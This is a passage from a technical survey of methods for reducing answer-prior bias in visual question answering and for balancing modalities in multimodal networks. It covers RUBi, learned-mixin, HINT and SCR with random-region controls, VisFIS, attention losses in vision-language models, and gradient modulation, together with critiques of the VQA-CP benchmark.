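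The same paper proposed GVQA, an architecture that separates recognising what is in the image from predicting what kind of answer the question needs, such as a colour. The recognition part works on the relevant area of the image and does not receive the opening words that identify the question type. On VQA-CP v2, GVQA scored 31.3%, compared with 25.0% for the Stacked Attention Network it was built on. Nearly all of the gain was on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.4 points.

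### Masking the answers with a question-only branch

The next methods kept the same architecture but changed the training. They added a second model that receives only the question, used it to account for the prior during training, and removed it before testing.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the question-only model to produce a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. The main model's scores (logits) are multiplied by this mask before the loss is computed:

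masked scores = f(image, question) ⊙ σ(n(question))

Here f is the main model, n is the question-only network, and ⊙ means multiplying the two values for each answer. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A second loss trains the question-only branch to predict the answer by itself.

Cadene and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about the colour of a banana. When the banana is yellow, the mask favours "yellow" and raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94. The loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from the example. When the banana is green, the same mask favours the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model learns more from the example than it would in ordinary training.

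On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' model from 38.5% to 47.1%. The gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, and number questions, where it rose from 12.8% to 20.3%. Accuracy on "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. In a simple control without a question-only model, sampling the training questions so that every answer was equally common within each question type raised overall accuracy to 42.1%.

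The researchers also compared the models' attention maps with the regions people consider relevant to each question. RUBi changed the correlation from 0.431 to 0.443 in their own model, from 0.191 to 0.210 in a Stacked Attention Network, and from 0.449 to 0.446 in UpDn, a widely used model that attends to detected objects. Attention maps are an imperfect measure of what a model uses, but these correlations provide little evidence that a 9-point increase in accuracy came from better visual grounding.

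### Letting a frozen model absorb the prior

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained the biased model first and then froze it. For VQA-CP, this model saw only which of 65 question types a question belonged to. Its probabilities b are then combined with the main model's probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The loss uses the combined prediction p̂, but training updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time. Clark and colleagues call this method the bias product. It resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. If the wording and the rest of the input are independent given the answer, the frozen model supplies the prior and the main model has to learn only the evidence from the rest of the input.

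A small example shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose nine in ten bananas in the training data are yellow, the only possible answers are "yellow" and "green", and the frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives each answer 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the correct answer's score with a gradient of size 1 − P(correct answer).

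| Banana in the image | P(correct), main model alone | Push in ordinary training | P(correct), ensemble | Push in ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (guessable) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green (not guessable) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In ordinary training, nine yellow bananas and one green one push the model towards "yellow" by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and towards "green" by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to prefer "yellow" whatever the image shows. In the ensemble, the push towards "yellow" is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the push towards "green" is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so they cancel. A general preference for "yellow" therefore doesn't help reduce the main model's loss, but connecting yellow pixels with "yellow" and green pixels with "green" still does.

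In practice, the bias product barely helped on VQA-CP v2, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 39.9%. Clark and colleagues found a possible reason in a synthetic language task with three classes. When the main model could tell that the frozen model was unreliable, it learned to cancel the frozen model's influence, and gave the class suggested by the bias a probability of only 22.5% where an unbiased model would give 33%. Their second method, the learned-mixin, therefore lets the main model decide how far to trust the prior on each example:

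p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The weight g(x) is never negative and is computed from the main model's last hidden layer. With g = 0 the frozen model has no effect, and with g = 1 the method is the bias product. With a learned g, the method scored 48.7%. During training, the main model can set g near zero and learn the prior itself, so a third version, learned-mixin +H, adds a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b) to keep the frozen model's contribution from becoming uniform. It scored 52.1%. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, because no suitable validation set existed.

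### Training on masked images and questions

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, went back to changing the training data, but without asking people to find new images. Their method automatically creates altered examples by hiding whatever seems to determine the answer.

To alter an image, the method first selects objects whose names resemble the nouns in the question and answer. It then estimates each object's contribution from the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that object's features, and removes the objects that contribute most. For a question such as "What colour is the man's tie?", this would remove the tie. To label the altered image, the model answers the question using only the removed objects. If it answers correctly, the model is trained to give that answer a score of zero for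 the altered image, on the assumption that what remains no longer supports it. A similar procedure hides the most important word in the question.

By itself, the method raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.7% to 41.2%. Added to learned-mixin +H, it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 59.0%, the best result at the time. On ordinary VQA v2, accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Chen and colleagues also report that the objects that most influenced the answers became more relevant to the questions. They measured relevance by the similarity between object names and the nouns in the question and answer. Their method uses the same similarity to select candidates for masking, so the training favours a higher relevance score whether or not the model gets better at reading the image.

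### Exploiting the reversal

By 2020, the best methods had raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by almost 20 points. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued that much of this progress was an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. VQA-CP was meant to simulate a test whose answer distribution is unknown, but researchers knew how it had been constructed, and a model could score much higher just by avoiding the answers that were common in training.

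To show how much, they built baselines that nobody would use in practice. One ignores the image and reads only the opening words of the question. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the inverse of each answer's frequency in training. Another trains a standard model and discards its top answer, whatever that is. A third, which is closer to published methods, shows the model each question with a random image as well as the right one, and penalises it for finding the correct answer from the random image:

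loss = usual loss + λ × P(correct answer | random image, question)

The table compares these baselines with the published methods on VQA-CP v2. The RUBi results use Cadene and colleagues' own architecture, and the two learned-mixin results come from Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no remedy | 42.3% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| RUBi | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 47.1% |
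| Learned-mixin +H | 69.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Learned-mixin +H with counterfactual samples | 84.4% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| Standard model, top answer discarded | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% |

On both yes-or-no and number questions, inverted random guessing beat RUBi and learned-mixin +H and came within about a point of the counterfactual samples. The scores on these questions are therefore not enough to tell whether the published methods were also guessing. On the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work, the published methods gained little, and the best result in the table is only about 2 points above UpDn with no remedy.

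Under the ensemble formula, a method could learn to invert the prior without anyone intending it. Suppose that g is fixed at 2 instead of 1 in the banana example. The frozen model then contributes odds of 81 to 1 in favour of yellow, although the true odds are 9 to 1. A main model with no useful information from the image would correct for this by learning odds of 9 to 1 in favour of green, the reverse of the training data. It would do badly on ordinary bananas and very well on a test set with the odds reversed. The published model need not behave this way, because its g varies between examples. But among the training examples that Clark and colleagues show, the version with the entropy penalty used values of g as high as 5.96.

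Choosing settings on the test set makes this more likely, because it favors settings that suit the reversal. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that most researchers had used the test set instead. In their experiments, the choice of settings and stopping point had a very large effect on results for yes-or-no and number questions.

Teney and colleagues also objected to the usual way of checking performance on ordinary data, which was to retrain the method on VQA v2 and test it there. Answers in VQA v2 are more evenly distributed, so a method that inverts the training distribution does little harm there. When they trained a model on VQA-CP with the random-image penalty at λ = 12, its accuracy on held-out questions from the same training data fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. When they retrained it on VQA v2, the drop appeared to be less than 3 points. The same objection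 applies to Chen and colleagues' report that their method cut the gap between accuracy on VQA v2 and VQA-CP from 9.2 points to 1.0, because each gap is between separately trained models.

The critique leaves open the possibility that some remedies work. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions, the random-image penalty with λ = 4 raised accuracy on the changed distribution by 2.0 points but lowered it on the original distribution by 2.3. Two methods from related papers did better. Unshuffling gained 4.7 points on the changed distribution and lost 0.8 on the original. Gradient supervision, which learns from counterfactual examples, gained about 1.4 points on both. That gain is small, but an improvement on both distributions is harder to explain by inversion.

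### The recommendations and later practice

Teney and colleagues recommended that researchers keep using VQA-CP but test the same trained model on both distributions, holding out 8,000 training questions to test it on the original one, and concentrate on "other" questions. They also recommended tuning baselines as carefully as new methods, checking that a stronger penalty has a stronger effect, and repeating experiments when differences are small. For future benchmarks, they proposed several kinds and degrees of distribution shift, more than one summary score, and tests on counterfactual examples.

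Later work followed this advice only in part. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), an extension of Chen and colleagues' method, added a second benchmark, GQA-OOD, to the two versions of VQA-CP. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) addressed another limitation, the need to specify the bias in advance, with a method that learns to model it. But a survey by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Robust Visual Question Answering*, still describes VQA v2 and VQA-CP as the most commonly used datasets for the original and changed distributions, respectively. Using this pair can hide a method's drawbacks if researchers retrain the model for each dataset. According to Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, diagnostic benchmarks of this generation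 still rely on fixed public test sets, so researchers can tune models on them.

Ma and colleagues also note in their survey that researchers had rarely studied these remedies in models that generate answers word by word, as current vision-language models do. Counterfactual examples have been easier to use with such models, both as tests and as training data for reinforcement learning. VQA-CP was also the main test for methods that train models to attend to image regions people have marked, so those methods' results need the same scrutiny.

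## Training models to look at the regions people mark

Question-only branches and frozen models discourage a network from using the prior, but they provide no information about which part of the image matters. In 2019, two research groups tried to supply that information with maps from an experiment in which people saw a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The maps covered less than a tenth of the questions. Both groups worked with UpDn, which has a feature vector for each detected object.

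### Measuring what an answer depends on

UpDn gives each object an attention weight before it predicts an answer, so the obvious method is to train these weights to match the human maps. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, found that this did not help on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test. Accuracy was 39.4% with the extra training and 39.5% without it. They argue that the layers after the attention step can still produce answers from the prior without using the visual content.

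They turned instead to gradients, which depend on every layer between the object and the answer. The sensitivity of an answer a to an object with feature vector v is:

S(a, v) = Σ ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂vₖ

The sum is over the components vₖ of the vector. A large value means that slightly increasing all the object's features would greatly raise the answer's probability. (Selvaraju and colleagues use the answer's score before conversion to a probability.) The measure is imperfect because opposite effects cancel. If one feature raises the probability and another lowers it equally, the sensitivity is zero, although the answer depends on both.

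To compare gradients with attention weights, Selvaraju and colleagues hid each object in turn and recorded how much the score of the predicted answer changed. This change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients and only 0.10 with attention weights.

### Two losses built on sensitivity

HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, trains the model to rank objects as people do. Each object gets a human score, which compares the average intensity of the map inside the object's box with the intensity outside it. The loss then adds up the pairs of objects that the model's sensitivities put in the wrong order:

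HINT loss = Σ |S(a, vᵢ) − S(a, vⱼ)| + λ × usual loss

Here, a is the correct answer. If people marked a banana as more important than a table, but the answer's sensitivity is 0.2 to the banana and 0.5 to the table, the pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP v2, and from 62.9% to 63.4% on ordinary VQA v2.

*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) addresses an error that HINT's loss does not cover. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the picture showed a banana. The score for "banana" depended on the banana region, as it should, but so did the score for "hot dog".

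Their method, SCR, starts with a small set of objects that probably matter. One loss trains the correct answer to be at least as sensitive to some object in this set as to any object outside it. A second loss takes the most influential object in the set, v*, and up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one:

SCR penalty = Σ w(a) × [S(a, v*) − S(correct answer, v*)]

The weight w(a) is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow". SCR reached 49.2% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with the attention maps and 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations. It also reduced the share of test questions on which the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v* than the correct one, from 35.5% to 19.6%. Part of this reduction comes from the higher accuracy, because the measure counts only wrong answers.

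One result suggested that the human annotations might not matter much. When Wu and Mooney instead chose objects by matching their names to nouns in the question and answer, accuracy was still 48.5%, although this method found only 57% of the objects from the written explanations.

### Repeating the training with meaningless regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested directly whether the regions mattered. They trained HINT and SCR with the human scores, and then again with meaningless ones. For the "irrelevant" version, they replaced each human score h with 1 − h, which favours the objects people ignored. For the random versions, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or afresh in every pass through the data. The results are averages over five runs:

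| Training | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Other | VQA-CP v2 training set | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no regions | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random (fixed) | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, random (redrawn) | 48.1% | 67.1% | 46.9% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
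| SCR, human | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random (fixed) | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| SCR, random (redrawn) | 49.2% | 74.7% | 45.1% | 69.6% | 61.5% |
| All answers pushed towards zero | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human regions and 8.0 with random ones. Redrawing the scores in every pass, which left no consistent region to learn, made no difference. The variants of each method did not differ significantly. Any two variants of a method were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of questions, while each variant agreed with the baseline in this way on 81 to 86%.

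Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses work by weakening the answer preferences the model learned in training. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test, so a weaker preference for "no" raises the test score. The table fits this explanation. Almost all the gain is on yes-or-no questions, and accuracy on the training set falls by 8 to 14 points for HINT and SCR. Accuracy also falls on VQA v2, where the answers that are common in training are also common in the test. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported on VQA v2 came from fine-tuning on the whole training set. When Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with human maps, as for VQA-CP, accuracy dropped.

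The last row of the table is a further check on this explanation. It comes from a loss that uses no regions at all:

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The second term pushes every answer's score towards zero, right or wrong. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9%. If a model could minimise this loss perfectly over all the data, every score would shrink by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ), and the order of the answers would not change. The gain therefore probably comes from disturbing a trained model rather than from a better objective.

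The human regions had some effect on sensitivity. HINT's rank correlation with the human maps was 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 after training on random regions and 0.01 for the baseline. But only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, meaning that the most influential object was among the three most relevant. Both figures were higher than with meaningless regions. On "other" questions, SCR did 2.9 points better with human regions than with random ones, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because training with a loss that used no regions did almost as well.

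The experiment established a control for any method that supervises where a model looks. The control is a second training run with the same loss and the same number of annotations, but with meaningless annotations. Only an improvement over that run can be due to the content of the real annotations.

### Supervision that passes the control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used this control and obtained a positive result. Their method adds four terms to the usual loss, each based on objects marked as important:

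- The model should still answer correctly when training hides the unimportant objects.
- When training hides the important objects, the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
- The answer's sensitivity to unimportant objects should be close to zero.
- Sensitivities should resemble the human scores.

They tested it on three datasets, re-split similarly to VQA-CP. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs.

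| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT-style loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR-style loss | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, correct regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS did worse with random regions than training on answers alone, so its gain depended on the content of the annotations. The 10.5-point gap on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit of correct regions, because wrong ones lower accuracy. VisFIS scored 4.7 points higher there than the best method that used no annotations. Accuracy on CLEVR-XAI test questions with the original answer frequencies also rose, from 71.4% to 72.8%, which would be unlikely if the model had only stopped relying on those frequencies. For VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues tested only "other"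 questions, which avoids the yes-or-no problem.

They also found that an explanation's similarity to the regions people marked predicted a correct answer only when the explanation was faithful. They tested faithfulness by keeping or hiding the objects the explanation ranked as important and measuring the change in the model's confidence. Among faithful explanations, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the explanation was most like the human ones and about 12.5% of the time when it was least like them. Among unfaithful explanations, similarity made almost no difference to accuracy.

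### Attention losses in vision-language models

When a current vision-language model generates an answer, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the visual tokens and words it can read. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, a CVPR workshop paper, report that on average only about 10.7% of this weight went to visual tokens in a counting task. They introduced a loss that penalises a share below 40%:

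loss = usual loss + 0.1 × max(0, 0.4 − share of attention on visual tokens)

Unlike HINT, this loss does not specify a region, so a model could satisfy it by attending to the background. Le and colleagues fine-tuned three models with and without the loss and tested them on synthetic circles and on photographs from FSC-147, a counting dataset.

| Model | Training | Circles | Photographs, validation | Photographs, test |
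|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis 2.5 | Ordinary | 84.9% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| Ovis 2.5 | With attention loss | 85.2% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Ordinary | 18.2% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | With attention loss | 30.4% | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | Ordinary | 63.1% | 16.9% | 14.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | With attention loss | 53.7% | 17.7% | 14.9% |

The only large gain was Qwen3-VL's 12 points on circles. But this model had scored 48.1% before any fine-tuning, so the attention loss only limited the damage that fine-tuning did. Many kinds of regularisation might do the same. Le and colleagues report no control with a meaningless target, such as forcing the same share of attention onto arbitrary text tokens, so their results do not show that more attention to the image caused even this gain. They conclude that attention regularisation is not sufficient and that future losses should also specify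 where to look.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) had already tried a loss of that kind in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*. It uses the KL divergence between a target map and the last answer token's attention over the image, averaged over layers. For a question about how often two lines cross, the target map highlights the crossings. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 62.6% to 70.2% on counting crossings and from 53.8% to 62.2% on deciding whether a line connects two points. Both datasets have balanced answers, so the gains probably don't come from the model forgetting a prior over answers. However, the main experiments do not include random maps, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the highlighted locations and how much from having an extra loss.

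Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, come closer to the control by comparing sources of regions under one attention loss. Their own method finds regions by experiment. It repaints one object at a time and keeps those whose change makes two large models lose confidence in the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B on NaturalBench, a set of questions that people find easy but models often get wrong:

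| Source of regions | Accuracy | Overlap with human regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | – |
| VisCoT | 80.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| Molmo2 | 83.0% | 0.63 |
| Repainting | 85.8% | 0.74 |

Regions from two of the sources lowered accuracy, so the benefit of the loss depends on the regions, whereas in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments the loss helped whichever regions were used. Accuracy also rose with the overlap, although Jojic and colleagues measured overlap on only 50 questions, all of which their method had managed to label. They did not try random or inverted regions, and they tuned the strength of the loss separately for each source. On three other benchmarks, repainting scored 0.3 to 2.5 points higher than training without regions.

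### Whether attention shows what a model uses

These losses are based on the assumption that a model uses an image through attention from its answer tokens. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-32B by blocking attention to the visual tokens from different parts of the sequence. When the model gave a count directly, blocking attention from the answer tokens caused no observed drop in accuracy on either synthetic scenes or photographs, but blocking it from the question tokens did. The model had apparently moved the visual information it needed into the question tokens before the answer began. A low attention share during the answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the image, and raising that share does not necessarily make the model use the image more.

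The result depends on the type of answer. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the image during the answer did reduce accuracy, but on synthetic scenes the effect disappeared once the model had written down the colours it needed. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret because, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, another route may compensate for the blocked one.

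Attention can still indicate which visual tokens matter. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026), accuracy fell considerably when text tokens were prevented from attending to the visual tokens that received the most attention, but changed little when the same was done for those that received the least. This is compatible with Osaka and colleagues' result because it concerns how attention is distributed over the image, not the total share of attention the image receives during the answer.

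Even so, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that visual tokens with a strong causal effect on the answer often lay outside the region of the relevant object. One possible reason is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so a background token can carry information about the object. If so, attention on the marked region would be an unreliable measure of grounding. Changing the object in the image avoids this problem because the change affects the information wherever the encoder puts it.

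## Slowing down the modality that learns fastest

Attention losses direct a model to part of an image. Other researchers have studied why training can leave a whole modality (a type of input, such as images, sound or text) underused, and tried to prevent this by adjusting the gradients that each modality's encoder receives. Most of their experiments use classifiers for short videos, not vision-language models.

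A network that receives video and sound should be at least as accurate as one that receives only video, because it could give the sound no weight. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that it is often less accurate. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics video dataset. Each modality, such as optical flow (movement between frames), had its own encoder, and a shared classifier used the combined features.

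| Inputs | Joint network | Best single modality |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (video) |
| Video and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (video) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (video) |

The joint networks almost always fitted the training videos better than the single-modality networks but did worse on new ones, so they were overfitting. Sound, which reached only 19.7% by itself, overfitted the most. Standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random features during training, raised accuracy to at most 0.3 points above video alone. *SiMO* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that detects objects with cameras and LiDAR (laser distance measurements), where the joint model did worse than LiDAR alone.

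### How one modality comes to dominate

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that joint training is greedy, meaning that a network comes to rely on the modality it can learn from fastest and then stops learning to use the others.

They studied networks with one branch per modality. The branches exchange information, and each makes its own prediction. To measure how much a branch depends on the other modality, the researchers replaced the information coming from that modality with its average over the training data. For a branch that processes colour video and also receives information from a depth camera, the conditional utilisation rate of depth is:

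u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

Here A is the branch's accuracy with the depth information, and A′ is its accuracy when the average replaces that information. In a network for recognising hand gestures, this rate was 0.63, so the colour branch lost most of its accuracy without depth. The rate for colour given depth was 0.01, so the depth branch lost almost none of its accuracy without colour.

As a control, Wu and colleagues trained networks on two copies of the same input. Many still relied mainly on one copy, but across repeated runs they favoured neither copy overall. When the inputs were two different modalities, the networks favoured the same one on average. Training therefore tends to settle on one input even when both are equally useful, and differences between the modalities affect which one. A gradient-based measure of learning speed followed the same pattern, as the greedy account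 predicts.

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, explain how a fast modality can hold back a slow one. In a simple joint classifier, the score for each answer is a sum:

score = score from sound + score from images + constant

Both encoders learn through the same gradient on the correct answer's score, 1 − P(correct answer). Suppose there are two possible answers, and the images raise the correct answer's score above the other's by only 0.2. The images alone would give the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the gradient would be 0.45. If the sound already adds 3 to that difference, the joint probability is 0.96 and the gradient is only 0.04, less than a tenth of what the image encoder would have received alone.

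Clark and colleagues use this effect deliberately in their ensembles, where the frozen model acts as the fast modality. They remove the frozen model before testing, whereas in joint training the fast modality stays in the network.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) instead attributes the problem to interference between features from different modalities, which share too few dimensions of the network's internal representation. If so, forcing the network to use a neglected modality more would mostly add noise unless the representation also gained room for that modality's features.

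### Weighting modalities by how well they generalise

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives more weight to modalities that generalise well. It has four steps:

1. Attach a separate classifier to each modality's encoder, alongside the joint classifier.
2. Train each of these for some time and measure G, the fall in its loss on held-out data, and O, the growth in the gap between its held-out and training losses.
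3. Give each classifier's loss a weight proportional to G/O², scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Train the whole network on the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose the held-out loss for video falls by 1.0 while the gap grows by 0.5, and the loss for sound falls by 0.4 while the gap grows by 1.0. Then G/O² is 4 for video and 0.4 for sound, so video gets ten times the weight.

On Kinetics, Gradient-Blending gave a weight of 0.630 to video, 0.014 to sound and 0.356 to the joint classifier. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 75.8% when Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights during training. Weighting all three losses equally reached only 70.8%, so the gain depended on the weights, not just the extra classifiers. The actions that improved most included clapping and laughing, which suggests that the network learned to use relevant sounds. On a sports dataset, however, Gradient-Blending scored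 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for video alone, so adding sound no longer reduced accuracy but barely improved it.

### Slowing the stronger modality

Peng and colleagues instead reduce the gradient of whichever modality is ahead. In each training batch, their method estimates the probability that each modality's part of the score would give to the correct answer by itself. The discrepancy ratio for sound is:

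ρ(sound) = sum of sound's probabilities / sum of the images' probabilities

The ratio for images is the inverse. The gradient of each encoder is then multiplied by a coefficient k:

k = 1 − tanh(α × ρ) if ρ > 1, and k = 1 otherwise

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. If sound gives the correct answers an average probability of 0.6 and images give them 0.3, then ρ(sound) is 2. With α = 0.5, k is 1 − tanh(1) = 0.24, so the sound encoder takes a step about a quarter of its usual size while the image encoder takes a full step. The correction does not shrink to zero as the modalities become equal. With the same α, a ratio just above 1 still cuts the gradient to 54% of its original size.

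Smaller gradients also vary less from batch to batch. Because that variation can help a network generalise, the full method adds random noise to the gradients. Peng and colleagues tested it on CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing emotions, and VGGSound, which covers 309 kinds of everyday sound events.

| Training | CREMA-D | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| Images only | 41.9% | 31.0% |
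| Joint | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Joint, modulation without noise | 59.0% | – |
| Joint, noise without modulation | 60.2% | 50.3% |
| Joint, modulation and noise | 61.9% | 50.6% |

Noise alone, which does not balance the modalities, produced 8.5 of the 10.2 points gained on CREMA-D and 1.2 of the 1.5 on VGGSound. Modulation alone also helped on CREMA-D, but combining the two added little. Much of the gain came without the mechanism proposed to explain it, as it did when Shrestha and colleagues used random image regions.

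### Later comparisons

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods on seven datasets under common settings in *BalanceBenchmark* and found a smaller gain from modulation. Their ordinary joint network already reached 65.5% on CREMA-D. Modulation added 2.3 points and Gradient-Blending 6.1, while MMPareto, which also gives each modality its own loss, added 14.5. On VGGSound, modulation added 0.2 points and Gradient-Blending 3.3. Nearly all of the methods beat ordinary joint training on most datasets.

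Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested modulation and three other balancing methods on two datasets of videos in which people express opinions. Averaged over five runs, the methods scored between 7.6 points below ordinary joint training and 1.2 points above it, and none helped consistently. Whenever text was among the inputs, the simpler approach of training each encoder separately and then training them together beat all the balancing methods. Kaffeza and colleagues did not test Gradient-Blending or MMPareto.

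### Why balance is the wrong target

A network can neglect a modality because the task doesn't require it. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on "modality collapse", in which a model fails to use one of its inputs, and lists four contributing factors: biased datasets, the behaviour of the models, training labels that describe images only coarsely, and tasks that need only one modality. One such task is classifying Wikipedia pages, where people found that the images tended to be distracting and misleading.

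Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, sped up the stronger modality instead of slowing it. On CREMA-D they multiplied the sound encoder's gradient by five, and accuracy rose. They argue that each modality's influence should be inversely proportional to the variance of its predictions, which is the standard way to average independent estimates. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. They estimate variance from how spread out a modality's predicted probabilities are. A spurious feature can also produce confident predictions, so this rule cannot guarantee that the favoured modality is the relevant one.

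Xu and colleagues also found that more balance is not always better. As they tuned two methods to reduce imbalance on CREMA-D, accuracy rose at first and then declined, and at the most balanced settings it could fall below that of ordinary joint training. They measured imbalance with Shapley values, which divide a network's accuracy between its inputs. With two modalities, the difference between these values reduces to:

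imbalance = |accuracy with only the first − accuracy with only the second|

This measure doesn't capture what the network does when it has both inputs. A network could get a perfect score of zero by being equally accurate from either input alone, without ever combining them.

Answering a question about an image usually requires combining information from both. For example, a model might be shown a yellow banana or a green one and asked "Is it yellow?" or "Is it green?" If the model adds a score for the question to a score for the image and answers "yes" when the total is positive, it cannot answer all four combinations correctly, however evenly it uses its inputs. The two combinations whose correct answer is "yes" need positive totals, and the two whose correct answer is "no" need negative ones. But each pair contains both questions and both images once, so the two totals in one pair must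 have the same sum as the two in the other. The simple classifier that Peng and colleagues analyse also adds scores in this way.

Kaffeza and colleagues tested modulation on a synthetic task in which the network had to combine two inputs to determine which one to trust. Either input alone gave roughly chance accuracy. A joint network scored 88%, but adding modulation lowered this to 76%. The modulation formula slowed learning from whichever input led in a given batch, even though neither was really ahead.

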